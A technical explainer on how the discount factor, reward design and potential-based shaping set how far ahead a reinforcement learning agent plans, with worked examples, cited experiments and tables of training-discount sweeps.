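# Changing how far ahead a reinforcement learning agent looks by altering its rewards and returns

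## What discounting does, and where it can be changed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

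Most algorithms maximise a slightly different sum. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The total is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and with γ = 0 only the next one counts at all.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from s onwards under a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. Subtract one from the other and the result, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage: what that single choice gains or loses. The Bellman equation, which *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places at the centre of the theory, ties the value of each state to the value of the next:

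V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the current step, s′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over chance. This equation lets an agent learn before an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) is over. In temporal-difference learning, the agent takes a step, compares V(s) with r + γV(s′), and moves V(s) a little towards the second number. In that update γ multiplies V(s′), an estimate that is mostly wrong early in training.

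### How far ahead a given γ reaches

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), and researchers commonly take that number as the horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. Small changes near 1 matter a great deal:

| γ | Horizon | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps |
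|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Discounting reduces the weight of rewards gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that is 300 steps away still contributes about 5 to the return, more than a reward of 4 on the very next step. A large enough reward can therefore influence an agent's choices from well beyond its nominal horizon, which is one reason γ alone does not determine how short-sighted an agent will be.

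### One letter, two jobs

Sometimes γ is part of the task, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) call inherent discounting in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. One case is money, where (1−γ)/γ works as an interest rate, so γ = 0.95 per year corresponds to about 5.3%. The other is a process that may end at any step with probability 1−γ, for reasons outside the agent's control.

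Many tasks have no such feature. The score of a video game is a plain sum, and so is the objective when developers train a language model. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models text generation as an undiscounted process in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the only reward comes with the last token. If a developer discounted at 0.99 per token, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get 0.004% of the credit for a correct result.

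The discount an algorithm uses can differ from the one that defines the task. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish an "evaluation" discount, which is fixed as part of the problem, from a "guidance" discount, which is a setting of the planner. Plainer names for these are the task discount (γ) and the training discount (γ′). A single program can contain both. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), language-model training sets γ = 1 because every response ends, but several implementations use a value slightly below 1 in the formula that estimates advantages, while leaving the final reward undiscounted.

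### Why practitioners train with a lower discount

The discount factor should in principle come from the task, but *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, is much more stable with a lower value, even when the objective has no discounting.

Learning gets harder as γ approaches 1, partly because returns become noisier. If every reward carries independent noise of variance 1, the variance of the return is 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. The effect of the action being evaluated may not grow at all. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes the consequences near γ = 1 as severe instability and slow convergence. Errors also accumulate, because each value estimate is computed from the next one. A constant error of size ε in every update can build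 up to ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the lower discount does to the update. Temporal-difference learning moves V(s) in proportion to r + γ′V(s′) − V(s). Multiply that by γ/γ′ and it becomes

(γ/γ′)r + γV(s′) − V(s) − ((γ−γ′)/γ′)V(s)

This form has the task discount again, slightly larger rewards, and a new last term that pulls every value towards zero. With γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, the pull is a tenth of the value. Statisticians call this sort of penalty regularisation and use it to stop a model from fitting noise in the data. On small random grid worlds, the lower discount brought value estimates closer to the truth when data were scarce, but it helped less when the data covered the states unevenly. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters did about as well there,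 so discounting is not special as a regulariser, though every algorithm already has a discount to adjust.

Jiang and colleagues reach a similar result by counting the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities when the rewards are fixed. At γ′ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, and it takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The number never falls as γ′ rises, and with ten states and two actions it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A lower γ′ can therefore leave fewer candidate policies and less room for overfitting. In their experiments on random problems of that size, with a task discount of 0.99, the best training discount could be below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the argument to agents that see only part of the state and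 find further support for short horizons in that setting.

A lower discount factor γ can also reduce computing time. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) quotes a bound on the number of iterations needed by policy iteration, a standard exact method. The bound is about fifteen times as large at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.99.

These theoretical results concern small problems or simple learners, but experiments with neural networks are consistent with them. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) trained agents on tasks of up to 2,000 steps with an undiscounted goal, and lower discount factors in training improved the final undiscounted score in every domain. In an extreme case, *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports three algorithms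 that barely improved on a random policy with a discount factor of 0.99 but learned well with 0, where the agent considers only the next reward. The experiment does not establish why, but Lefebvre and Durand show that training with γ′ = 0 does not reduce performance when the agent's actions have no influence on which state comes next.

### Two paths and a threshold

When actions do influence what comes next, a low training discount has a price. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, give about the smallest example possible. The agent makes one choice, left or right, and the episode lasts two steps. Left pays 0.5 and then 0.5. Right pays 0 and then 2. The plain totals are 1 and 2, so the agent should go right. With a training discount the comparison is between

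left: 0.5 + 0.5γ′  and  right: 2γ′

Right is better when 1.5γ′ > 0.5, which means γ′ > 1/3. At γ′ = 0.2, left is worth 0.6 and right 0.4, so an agent that has learned perfectly goes left and collects half the reward it could have. More data will not help, because left is the optimal choice at that discount factor.

The critical discount of a task is the lowest training discount above which the discounted problem still has the optimal policy of the undiscounted task. For this task it is one third. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that, with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal for all discounts sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik retell it, uses the fact that the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies that are not always equal can therefore cross only finitely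 many times below 1, and their ranking does not change after the last crossing. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* that, for episodes of limited length, a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted return.

The words "above which" in the definition are important. It is tempting to think that a policy which is optimal at some discount stays optimal at every higher one, and this is false. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a choice between three actions with these discounted returns:

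- action 1: 1
- action 2: 6γ − 8γ²
- action 3: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

Action 1 is best below γ = 1/4, worse than action 2 between 1/4 and 1/2, and best again from 1/2 upwards. Someone who tested γ = 0.1, saw the right behaviour and raised γ to 0.4 to be safe would get the wrong behaviour. At exactly 3/4, action 3 ties with action 1, so a solver may return either, even though action 3 has an undiscounted total of only 8/9. The two authors therefore define a stricter threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every optimal policy of the discounted problem is Blackwell-optimal. In this example it is 3/4, although action 1 is already optimal from 1/2. They also show that in a problem with just two policies, the optimal policy can switch between them any number of times as γ rises.

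Knowing that a threshold exists doesn't help much in finding it. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a general upper bound on it, but for a problem with two states, coin-flip transitions and rewards of −½, 0 or ½, their formula guarantees that a discount factor is above the threshold only if it exceeds roughly 1 − 10⁻¹¹. This bound covers the worst case over all such problems, and no learning algorithm could use a discount factor that close to 1.

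A higher training discount is also not always better for a task with a deadline. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) presents a small task that lasts 12 steps, with a large reward in one place and a small one in another. The training objective did not include the deadline. At high discounts, the optimal policy under that objective heads for the large reward first and runs out of time before it reaches the small one. At low discounts, it takes the small reward on the way and gets both. The best discount was high in one of the paper's three test tasks, low in another and intermediate in the third.

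So a practitioner with a long, undiscounted task usually needs γ′ above an unknown critical value and below the point where learning breaks down. Tessler and Mannor trained agents with discounts from 0.9 to 1 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and scored them all on the undiscounted total. Performance peaked near 0.99, a horizon of only a tenth of a full episode, and fell on both sides. They attribute the fall above 0.99 to unstable training, which is hard to dispute because those discounts are closer to the true objective. They attribute the fall below 0.99 to the discount dropping under the critical value. This is plausible but less certain, because they infer it from the shape of the curve and do not compute Hopper's critical discount. The experiment also used only one algorithm and five random seeds per setting.

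### Changing the look-ahead without changing γ′

If no training discount is both high enough for the task and low enough for the algorithm, something else has to change. The two-path task shows that changing the rewards can work. With γ′ at 0.3, just under the threshold, raising the last reward on the right from 2 to 3 makes going right worth 0.9 against 0.65 for going left, so the agent now takes the better path. A change in rewards can just as easily make the agent choose the worse path. If the first reward on the left in the original task rises from 0.5 to 1.2, right still has the larger total, 2 against 1.7, but the threshold climbs from 1/3 to 0.8, and an agent with γ′ = 0.7 that used to go right now goes left.

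Neither change touched γ′. What changed was the effective discounting: how much the agent's behaviour favours earlier rewards of the original task, whatever discount factor the algorithm uses. (The same arithmetic also describes a reward function by its subjective discount, the lowest discount down to which it still makes the intended policy optimal.)

The interaction appears in real training too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained an agent to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search algorithm, using several reward functions and five discounts from 0.99 to 1. With a rescaled reward, the two highest discounts, 0.9998 and 1, were the most robust choices on three of four problem sizes. With a shifted reward, 0.99 gave the steadiest learning, and higher discounts tended to end in worse results. It therefore makes little sense to look for the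 best γ′ before fixing the rewards.

A designer can alter effective discounting in four places, either leaving γ′ alone or deliberately setting it apart from the task discount. The most obvious is the rewards, where the designer can add a bonus, subtract a penalty at every step or substitute a new reward function. The second is the ending of episodes, since late rewards are less likely to arrive if an episode may stop early. The third is the value update, where van Seijen and colleagues pass the values through a logarithm so that low discount factors work better. The fourth is the return used for training, which can differ from the score used for evaluation. Ayoub and colleagues discount a language model's reward for a correct answer according to the length of its reasoning, but still judge the model by plain accuracy.

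## Measuring how far ahead a reward function makes an agent look

Before changing a reward function, a designer should measure how much look-ahead it already requires. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy at the task's discount factor, but one may keep that policy optimal down to a much lower discount factor than the other.

### The subjective discount

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) start with a target policy, the behaviour the designer wants. They call a reward function correct if it makes that policy optimal at the task discount γ. The reward function's subjective discount is the smallest γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal at every discount from γ̃ to γ. The agent still trains at γ, so γ̃ describes only the reward function.

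They tested the idea on a small textbook grid world where the agent tries to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. Of about ten million random reward functions, 5,000 were correct. They trained agents on the correct ones with Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that learns action values, and counted how often the agent preferred the target action. The counts varied widely, and agents reliably learned fast from reward functions with low subjective discounts.

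Binary search finds γ̃ quickly. It first solves the problem at a discount halfway between 0 and γ. If the target policy is optimal there, it moves to a lower discount, and otherwise to a higher one. Ten rounds locate γ̃ to within about 0.001.

Binary search can give the wrong answer if the optimal policy switches more than once as the discount changes. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which going left gives an immediate reward of 10 and going right gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The return from going right is 50γ − 50γ², so right is better only for discounts between about 0.28 and 0.72. Raising the left reward to 12 shrinks that range to 0.4–0.6. If the task discount is then 0.75 and the target is left, binary search first tries 0.375, finds that left is optimal, moves down and ends near 0, although the true subjective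 discount is 0.6. Checking a grid of discounts between the search's answer and the task discount guards against this error and takes little computation.

### Computing rewards that need less look-ahead

None of the random reward functions had a subjective discount much below 0.55. Sowerby and colleagues therefore compute rewards directly with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Let D(s, i) be the discounted number of visits to states of type i (goal, lava or ordinary ground, say) when the agent starts in s and follows the target policy. If R(i) is the reward for type i, then

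V(s) = Σᵢ D(s, i) R(i)

Let Dₐ(s, i) be the same count when the agent first takes some other action a. The program chooses the rewards R(i), all between −1 and 1, and a number δ. It makes δ as large as possible while requiring, for every state and every action other than the target action, that

Σᵢ D(s, i) R(i) ≥ Σᵢ Dₐ(s, i) R(i) + δ

This must hold both when visits are discounted at γ and when they are discounted at a chosen lower value γ̃. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state, and δ is a lower bound on it across all states and both discounts. Without the limits on R(i), the problem would have no solution, since doubling every reward doubles every gap. The program checks only these two discounts, so a designer should also check the ones in between.

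On the grid world, this method reduced the subjective discount to practically zero. The textbook rewards are −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for lava, and the program produced −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent preferred the target action 88,364 times with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the textbook ones, an improvement of about 6%.

When Sowerby and colleagues ran the program for values of γ̃ from 0 to 1, however, agents learned fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest. They suggest that this is a form of regularisation, like the one Jiang and colleagues found for low training discounts. That explanation doesn't fit well, because these agents all trained at the full task discount. The action gap may be a simpler explanation. Requiring the target policy to be optimal at a second discount adds constraints, which can lower the largest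 possible δ but can't raise it. Very low values of γ̃ may therefore leave gaps so small that errors in the value estimates hide them. Sowerby and colleagues anticipated this problem and required δ to be at least 0.01. No experiment has tested which explanation is correct.

The method's main weakness is that it needs the target policy and the transition probabilities, and anyone who has both hardly needs reinforcement learning. All three of its inventors concede as much in a later paper: Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, call the approach impractical for this reason. Their alternative requires only a ranking of states. With obstacles, ordinary states and goals, where obstacles and goals are states the agent cannot leave, the rule is

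r(obstacle) < r(ordinary)/(1−γ) < r(goal)

The middle term is the value of wandering through ordinary states forever. Rewards that follow this rule lead to a policy that no other policy beats, where beating it means reaching goals at least as early and avoiding obstacles at least as long, and doing better on at least one of the two. Giving lava the lowest reward and the goal the highest is not enough to guarantee this. Of 1,000 random reward functions with that ordering, 90.5% led to a policy that another policy beat.

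### The 60-state chain

A simpler environment shows what the numbers mean. The agent starts at the left end of a row of 60 states and has to walk right to the goal, with a task discount of 0.95. Sowerby and colleagues compared several reward functions:

| Rewards | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none |
| −1 per step | 0.925 |
| −1 per step, +1 at the goal | 0.924 |
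| −1 per step, −0.7 at 19 subgoals, +1 at the goal | 0.951 |
| Subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 0.823 |
| A separate designed reward in every state | 0.213 |

The action gaps of the first three reward functions at the task discount are about 0.0024, 0.0485 and 0.0509. These values can be reproduced by calculating how much return the agent loses if it wastes its first move. With only a goal reward, the reward arrives one step late and loses 5% of its discounted value, which is 0.0024. With step penalties, the agent receives one extra penalty 59 steps later, which lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. With both, the two losses add up. The same mistake therefore lowers the return twenty times as much with step penalties as with only a goal reward.

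In all three cases, walking right is optimal at every discount above 0, so by the plain definition all three would have a subjective discount of practically zero. The values in the table come from the extra requirement that the gap be at least 0.01. With the goal reward, the gap is smaller than that at every discount, so the goal reward has no subjective discount. If the required gap were 0.001, the step penalty would have a subjective discount of about 0.89 instead of 0.925. Subjective discounts are comparable only when the reward range and the required gap are the same.

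Subgoals helped only when their rewards were well chosen. The equal subgoal rewards scored 0.951, no lower than the task discount, and agents learned more slowly with them than with no subgoals. The rising rewards worked much better. Dense rewards (a reward in every state) also need to be chosen well. Agents did much worse with a second dense reward function, whose action gap was near zero, than with the designed one.

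Step penalties also outperform a goal reward for a reason that has little to do with look-ahead. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that start with all value estimates at zero. With a goal reward, every action looks equally good until the agent happens to reach the goal, so it wanders at random. In the worst case, the number of steps it needs to get there grows exponentially with the number of states. In a 60-state chain where each wrong move sends the agent back to the start, random choices would need about 10¹⁸ steps. With a penalty per step, actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new ones. The number of steps then grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

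In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), the same two researchers proved that changing the initial values also removes the exponential cost. A designer who wants only better exploration can therefore leave the rewards alone. (Step costs can also change which policy is optimal, a separate matter from learning speed.)

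### Other ways to measure look-ahead

Look-ahead can also be measured in steps instead of discounts. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an older measure by Laud and DeJong, the reward horizon, which counts the decisions between an action and an informative reward. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, builds on related work and computes the action gap with a hard cutoff. The calculation follows the target policy, ignores every reward more than h steps away, and compares the target action with the alternatives. In the two-path task from the previous section, going right trails by 0.5 when only the immediate reward counts and leads by 1 when the next one counts too, so one step of look-ahead is enough. Devidze adds up these gaps over several cutoffs and searches for rewards that make the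 total large while leaving most states without reward. This avoids choosing a single γ̃, but it needs the same detailed knowledge of the task.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures how much data a simple planner needs. The planner tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each attempt m times with random moves, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average total. With A actions available, the effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the planner usually finds an optimal policy. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns 1, it is short, and it is just as short when all those rewards arrive at the end of the episode. Delay alone therefore doesn't hurt this planner, which does not discount, as long as random play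 still shows which first move was better, but it can hurt a learner trained with a low discount factor.

In the small deterministic environments that the agents solved, sample-count estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of samples PPO used and 0.74 with the number DQN used. PPO and DQN are two standard deep learning algorithms. The estimates predicted the effect of changing the rewards less well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Computing the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the environment.

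Where no such table exists, one can only train at many discounts and compare the results. Samiei and colleagues did this in a grid world with 40 rewards in two clusters. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the clusters were tight and about 32 when the rewards were more spread out. Making rewards rarer also raised the best discount. Their agents stored values in a table rather than a neural network, so network instability cannot explain the pattern.

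### When more look-ahead lowers the score

Setting the training discount as high as the algorithm can handle can be the wrong choice, even for an agent that learns perfectly, as three 12-step tasks from van Seijen and colleagues show. In these tasks, the performance metric is the undiscounted total reward over 12 steps, while the learning metric is a discounted sum with no time limit. The metric gap is the score an agent loses by following the optimal policy for the learning metric instead of the best policy for the performance metric.

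In the task where high discount factors are best, the agent has to accept a small penalty now to get a large reward later. A low discount factor shrinks the reward much more than the penalty, so the agent won't accept the penalty.

Low discount factors work best in the task from the previous section where a far-sighted agent runs out of time. The pattern is similar without the deadline if performance is measured by the number of steps needed to collect everything, because the far-sighted agent takes the longer route.

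An intermediate discount is best in the windy task. At each step the wind has a 40% chance of pushing the agent left, whatever action it takes, possibly into a penalty. A detour reduces this risk. Delay barely reduces the return at a discount near 1, which favours long detours, but at a low discount it reduces the return so much that the risky route looks better. No discount eliminates the metric gap, because the best policy depends on how many steps remain and the policy that is optimal under discounting does not.

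### Sweeping the training discount

In practice, the experimenter fixes the performance metric, including the real time limit, before any training, then scores every agent on the original rewards, whatever rewards and discount it trained with. Worst-case bounds on the critical discount, such as those in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026), do not replace this test on the actual task.

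The next step is to choose the discounts. Equal steps in γ′ waste most of the runs on short horizons, so it is better to double the horizon each time, as Samiei and colleagues did: 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on to 0.998, and finally 1. Each value needs several random seeds, because the spread between their results helps with the diagnosis.

The undiscounted scores from Tessler and Mannor's experiment on the Hopper robot show what such a sweep looks like:

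| Training discount | Horizon | Mean score | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 541 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 612 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 874 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,755 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,015 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,536 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,215 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1,474 | 2,682 |

The scores at γ′ = 0.99 and 0.995 are too close to tell apart with five seeds. At γ′ = 1, the best seed scored almost twice the average, so training could find a much better policy, but most runs did not. This is typical of unstable learning. At 0.97 and below, even the best seed scored poorly, as one would expect if the training objective favours the wrong policy.

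But consistently poor scores do not prove that the horizon is too short. Van Seijen and colleagues trained agents on a 50-state chain where the same policy is optimal at every discount, so the metric gap is always zero. Agents with a table of values did well at all discounts, but those that shared parameters between neighbouring states failed below a certain discount, and the objective was not the cause.

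The obvious suspect was a small action gap, but multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times as large, changed almost nothing. Nor did raising all values by 100, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values. Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the problem is how much the gaps differ between states. At γ′ = 0.5, for example, the gap halves with each step away from the goal, and over 50 states it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵. An approximation accurate enough near the goal is then useless far away. (Taking the logarithm of the values, as they do, evens out the gaps.)

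Another comparison can show whether an agent does poorly because of its objective or because of how it learned. It measures the return of two policies, one trained at a discount of 0.99 and one at 0.97, using the 0.97 discount and the same starting states. If the policy trained at 0.99 gets the higher return, the other agent failed to optimize its own objective, and the learning algorithm needs work. If the policy trained at 0.97 gets the higher return but a lower undiscounted score, its objective is too short-sighted, and the remedy is a higher discount or different rewards.

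Testing a second algorithm is also worth the effort. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) raised the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 on simulated robots whose tasks never end, and most results got much worse. On a swimming robot, however, two algorithms, TD3 and SAC, improved about eightfold over a random policy's score, while a third, DDPG, lost 89%. A researcher who tested only DDPG would have concluded that 0.99 was high enough for the swimmer. Adding 100 to every reward also hurt all the algorithms on that robot, so when a run is unstable at a high discount, it may be worth checking the average reward before shortening the horizon.

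## Testing whether a change of reward keeps the optimal policy

Sowerby and colleagues could check their new rewards directly because they already knew which policy they wanted. Most designers don't know the best policy in advance, so they need a guarantee that whichever policy was best under the old rewards is still best under the new ones. Researchers have proved this for a few kinds of reward change. The proofs hold for one discount factor at a time, so it is easy to lose the guarantee by accidentally using a different one.

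### Three levels of guarantee

A change of reward should at least be policy-preserving, meaning that it keeps the set of optimal policies the same. It may still change how the other policies rank. Suppose an episode is a single choice between three actions with rewards of 3, 2 and 0. If the rewards become 3, 0 and 2, the first action is still the best, but an agent that only finds the second-best action now gets 0 on the original scale instead of 2. Practical algorithms often don't find an optimal policy, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

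A still stronger guarantee is that the new rewards lead to the same preference between any two probability distributions over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up individual runs. Keeping individual trajectories in the same order by return does not ensure this. For example, suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 3 and a coin flip between 0 and 10. The flip is better on average, by 5 to 3. Replacing every reward with its square root keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but the flip is then worth 1.58 on average and the sure reward 1.73, so the optimal policy changes.

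The main kinds of change compare as follows, where R′ is the new reward and s′ the next state:

| Change | Formula | Optimal policies | Ranking of policies | Preferences between gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | R′ = cR, with c > 0 | same | same | same |
| Potential-based shaping | R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | same | same | same, from a given start |
| Redistribution over next states | E[R′] = E[R] for every state and action | same | same | may differ |
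| General optimality-preserving change | E[R′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for optimal actions | same | may differ | may differ |
| Clipping | R′ = R, cut off at −1 and 1 | may differ | may differ | may differ |

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they added that only scaling and shaping preserve preferences between all gambles. Both results assume a finite number of states and actions, fixed transition probabilities and a fixed γ. They matter for inverse reinforcement learning because it infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, and so cannot distinguish rewards that produce the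 same behaviour.

### Scaling, and moving reward between outcomes

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The one practical exception is for algorithms, such as SAC, that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Scaling the rewards up makes that bonus relatively less important, so the agent becomes more deterministic. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution leave the policies of such algorithms unchanged, but scaling does not.

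Redistribution changes the reward for each possible next state without changing the action's average reward. If an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and pays 1 either way, the designer can pay 2 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B. Action values average over the next state, so they stay the same, and so does the value of every policy. The ranking of individual runs does change, since a run through A now has a higher return than one through B. The designer can also set the reward for an impossible transition to any value.

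This equivalence depends entirely on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third. One reward function might give 1 for all three moves, and another −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the agent always moves straight, so the first function gives it 1 for going right and the second gives it −1. The same problem can arise when a designer trains an agent in a simulator and deploys it on a real robot, because the two never have exactly the same transition probabilities. Rewards that depend only on the state and the action avoid this problem, because they leave nothing to redistribute among the possible next states.

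### Choosing a new value function

The widest policy-preserving class comes from Skalse and colleagues. The designer picks any function Ψ that assigns a number to each state, then sets the new rewards so that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality when a is an optimal action under the old rewards and strict inequality when it isn't. This is the Bellman equation for an optimal policy, with Ψ as the new optimal value function. Actions that were optimal reach the value Ψ(s), and all others fall short of it.

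The designer has a lot of freedom in choosing the new rewards. In the two-path task from the first section, going right is optimal only at discounts above 1/3. With Ψ = 0 everywhere, the designer can instead give a reward of 0 for going right, −1 for going left and 0 afterwards. Going right is then optimal even at a discount of zero, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead.

The drawback is that the designer has to know the optimal actions, which also made the linear program of Sowerby and colleagues impractical. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) aims to avoid this requirement by using the agent's own estimates. As Bahrpeyma describes the method, it starts with an exploration bonus and corrects it during training so that actions that look worse for the task stay worse once the bonus is included. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, the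 corrected bonus still helped exploration, whereas earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploring without a bonus. The guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy, and it depends on the accuracy of the value estimates used in the correction.

### The shaping theorem

Rewarding an agent for each move towards a goal can change which policy is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper that introduced a remedy, uses a bicycle as an example. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can repeat this forever and collect more than the reward for reaching the goal. The same problem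 occurred in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The remedy is to pay for progress and charge the same amount for losing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and add the bonus

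F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each step. They proved that a bonus of this form never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the potential and whatever the task. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace this half of the theorem back to work by Porteus in 1975.)

The proof takes a few lines. Along any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

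Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence this number, because it depends only on where the trajectory starts. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the optimal policy does not change.

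Applied to action values, the same argument gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every policy. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order and the action gap stay the same. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal: a policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum from some state without the bonus falls exactly 0.1 short with it. Only comparisons between different starting states can change, because −Φ(s₀) then differs, but a policy doesn't choose where it starts.

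Tasks with γ = 1 need extra conditions, because γᵀ no longer shrinks. Klassen lists them: there must be a final state with no further rewards, and every policy must reach it with probability 1. (Episodes that end also restrict the potential of the final state, even with γ below 1.)

### What necessity does and does not mean

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) reproduces in an appendix. If a bonus does not have the potential-based form, then there are some transition probabilities and some reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. These are chosen after the bonus is fixed, so the bonus may still be harmless in the designer's own task. People often misread the converse as a ban on every bonus that is not potential-based.

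For example, suppose an agent with the bicycle bonus stands next to the goal and the discount is 0.99. Going back and forth once earns −1 + 2 × 0.99 = 0.98, but it also delays the reward of 100 by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by 1.99, so the agent goes straight to the goal, as it should. At a discount of 0.999, the same detour earns 0.998 and the delay reduces the value by only 0.2, so the agent keeps repeating the detour and never reaches the goal. The optimal policy changes at a discount of about 0.995. A designer who tested this bonus at 0.99 and later raised the discount to make the agent more far-sighted would get a far worse policy.

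Potential-based bonuses are thus the only ones guaranteed to keep the optimal policy without any knowledge of the task. With such knowledge, many other bonuses from the general class above can be used safely. *Reward Shaping* adds that the converse relies on a strong assumption about which transitions are possible, and that later work proved a similar result under weaker assumptions.

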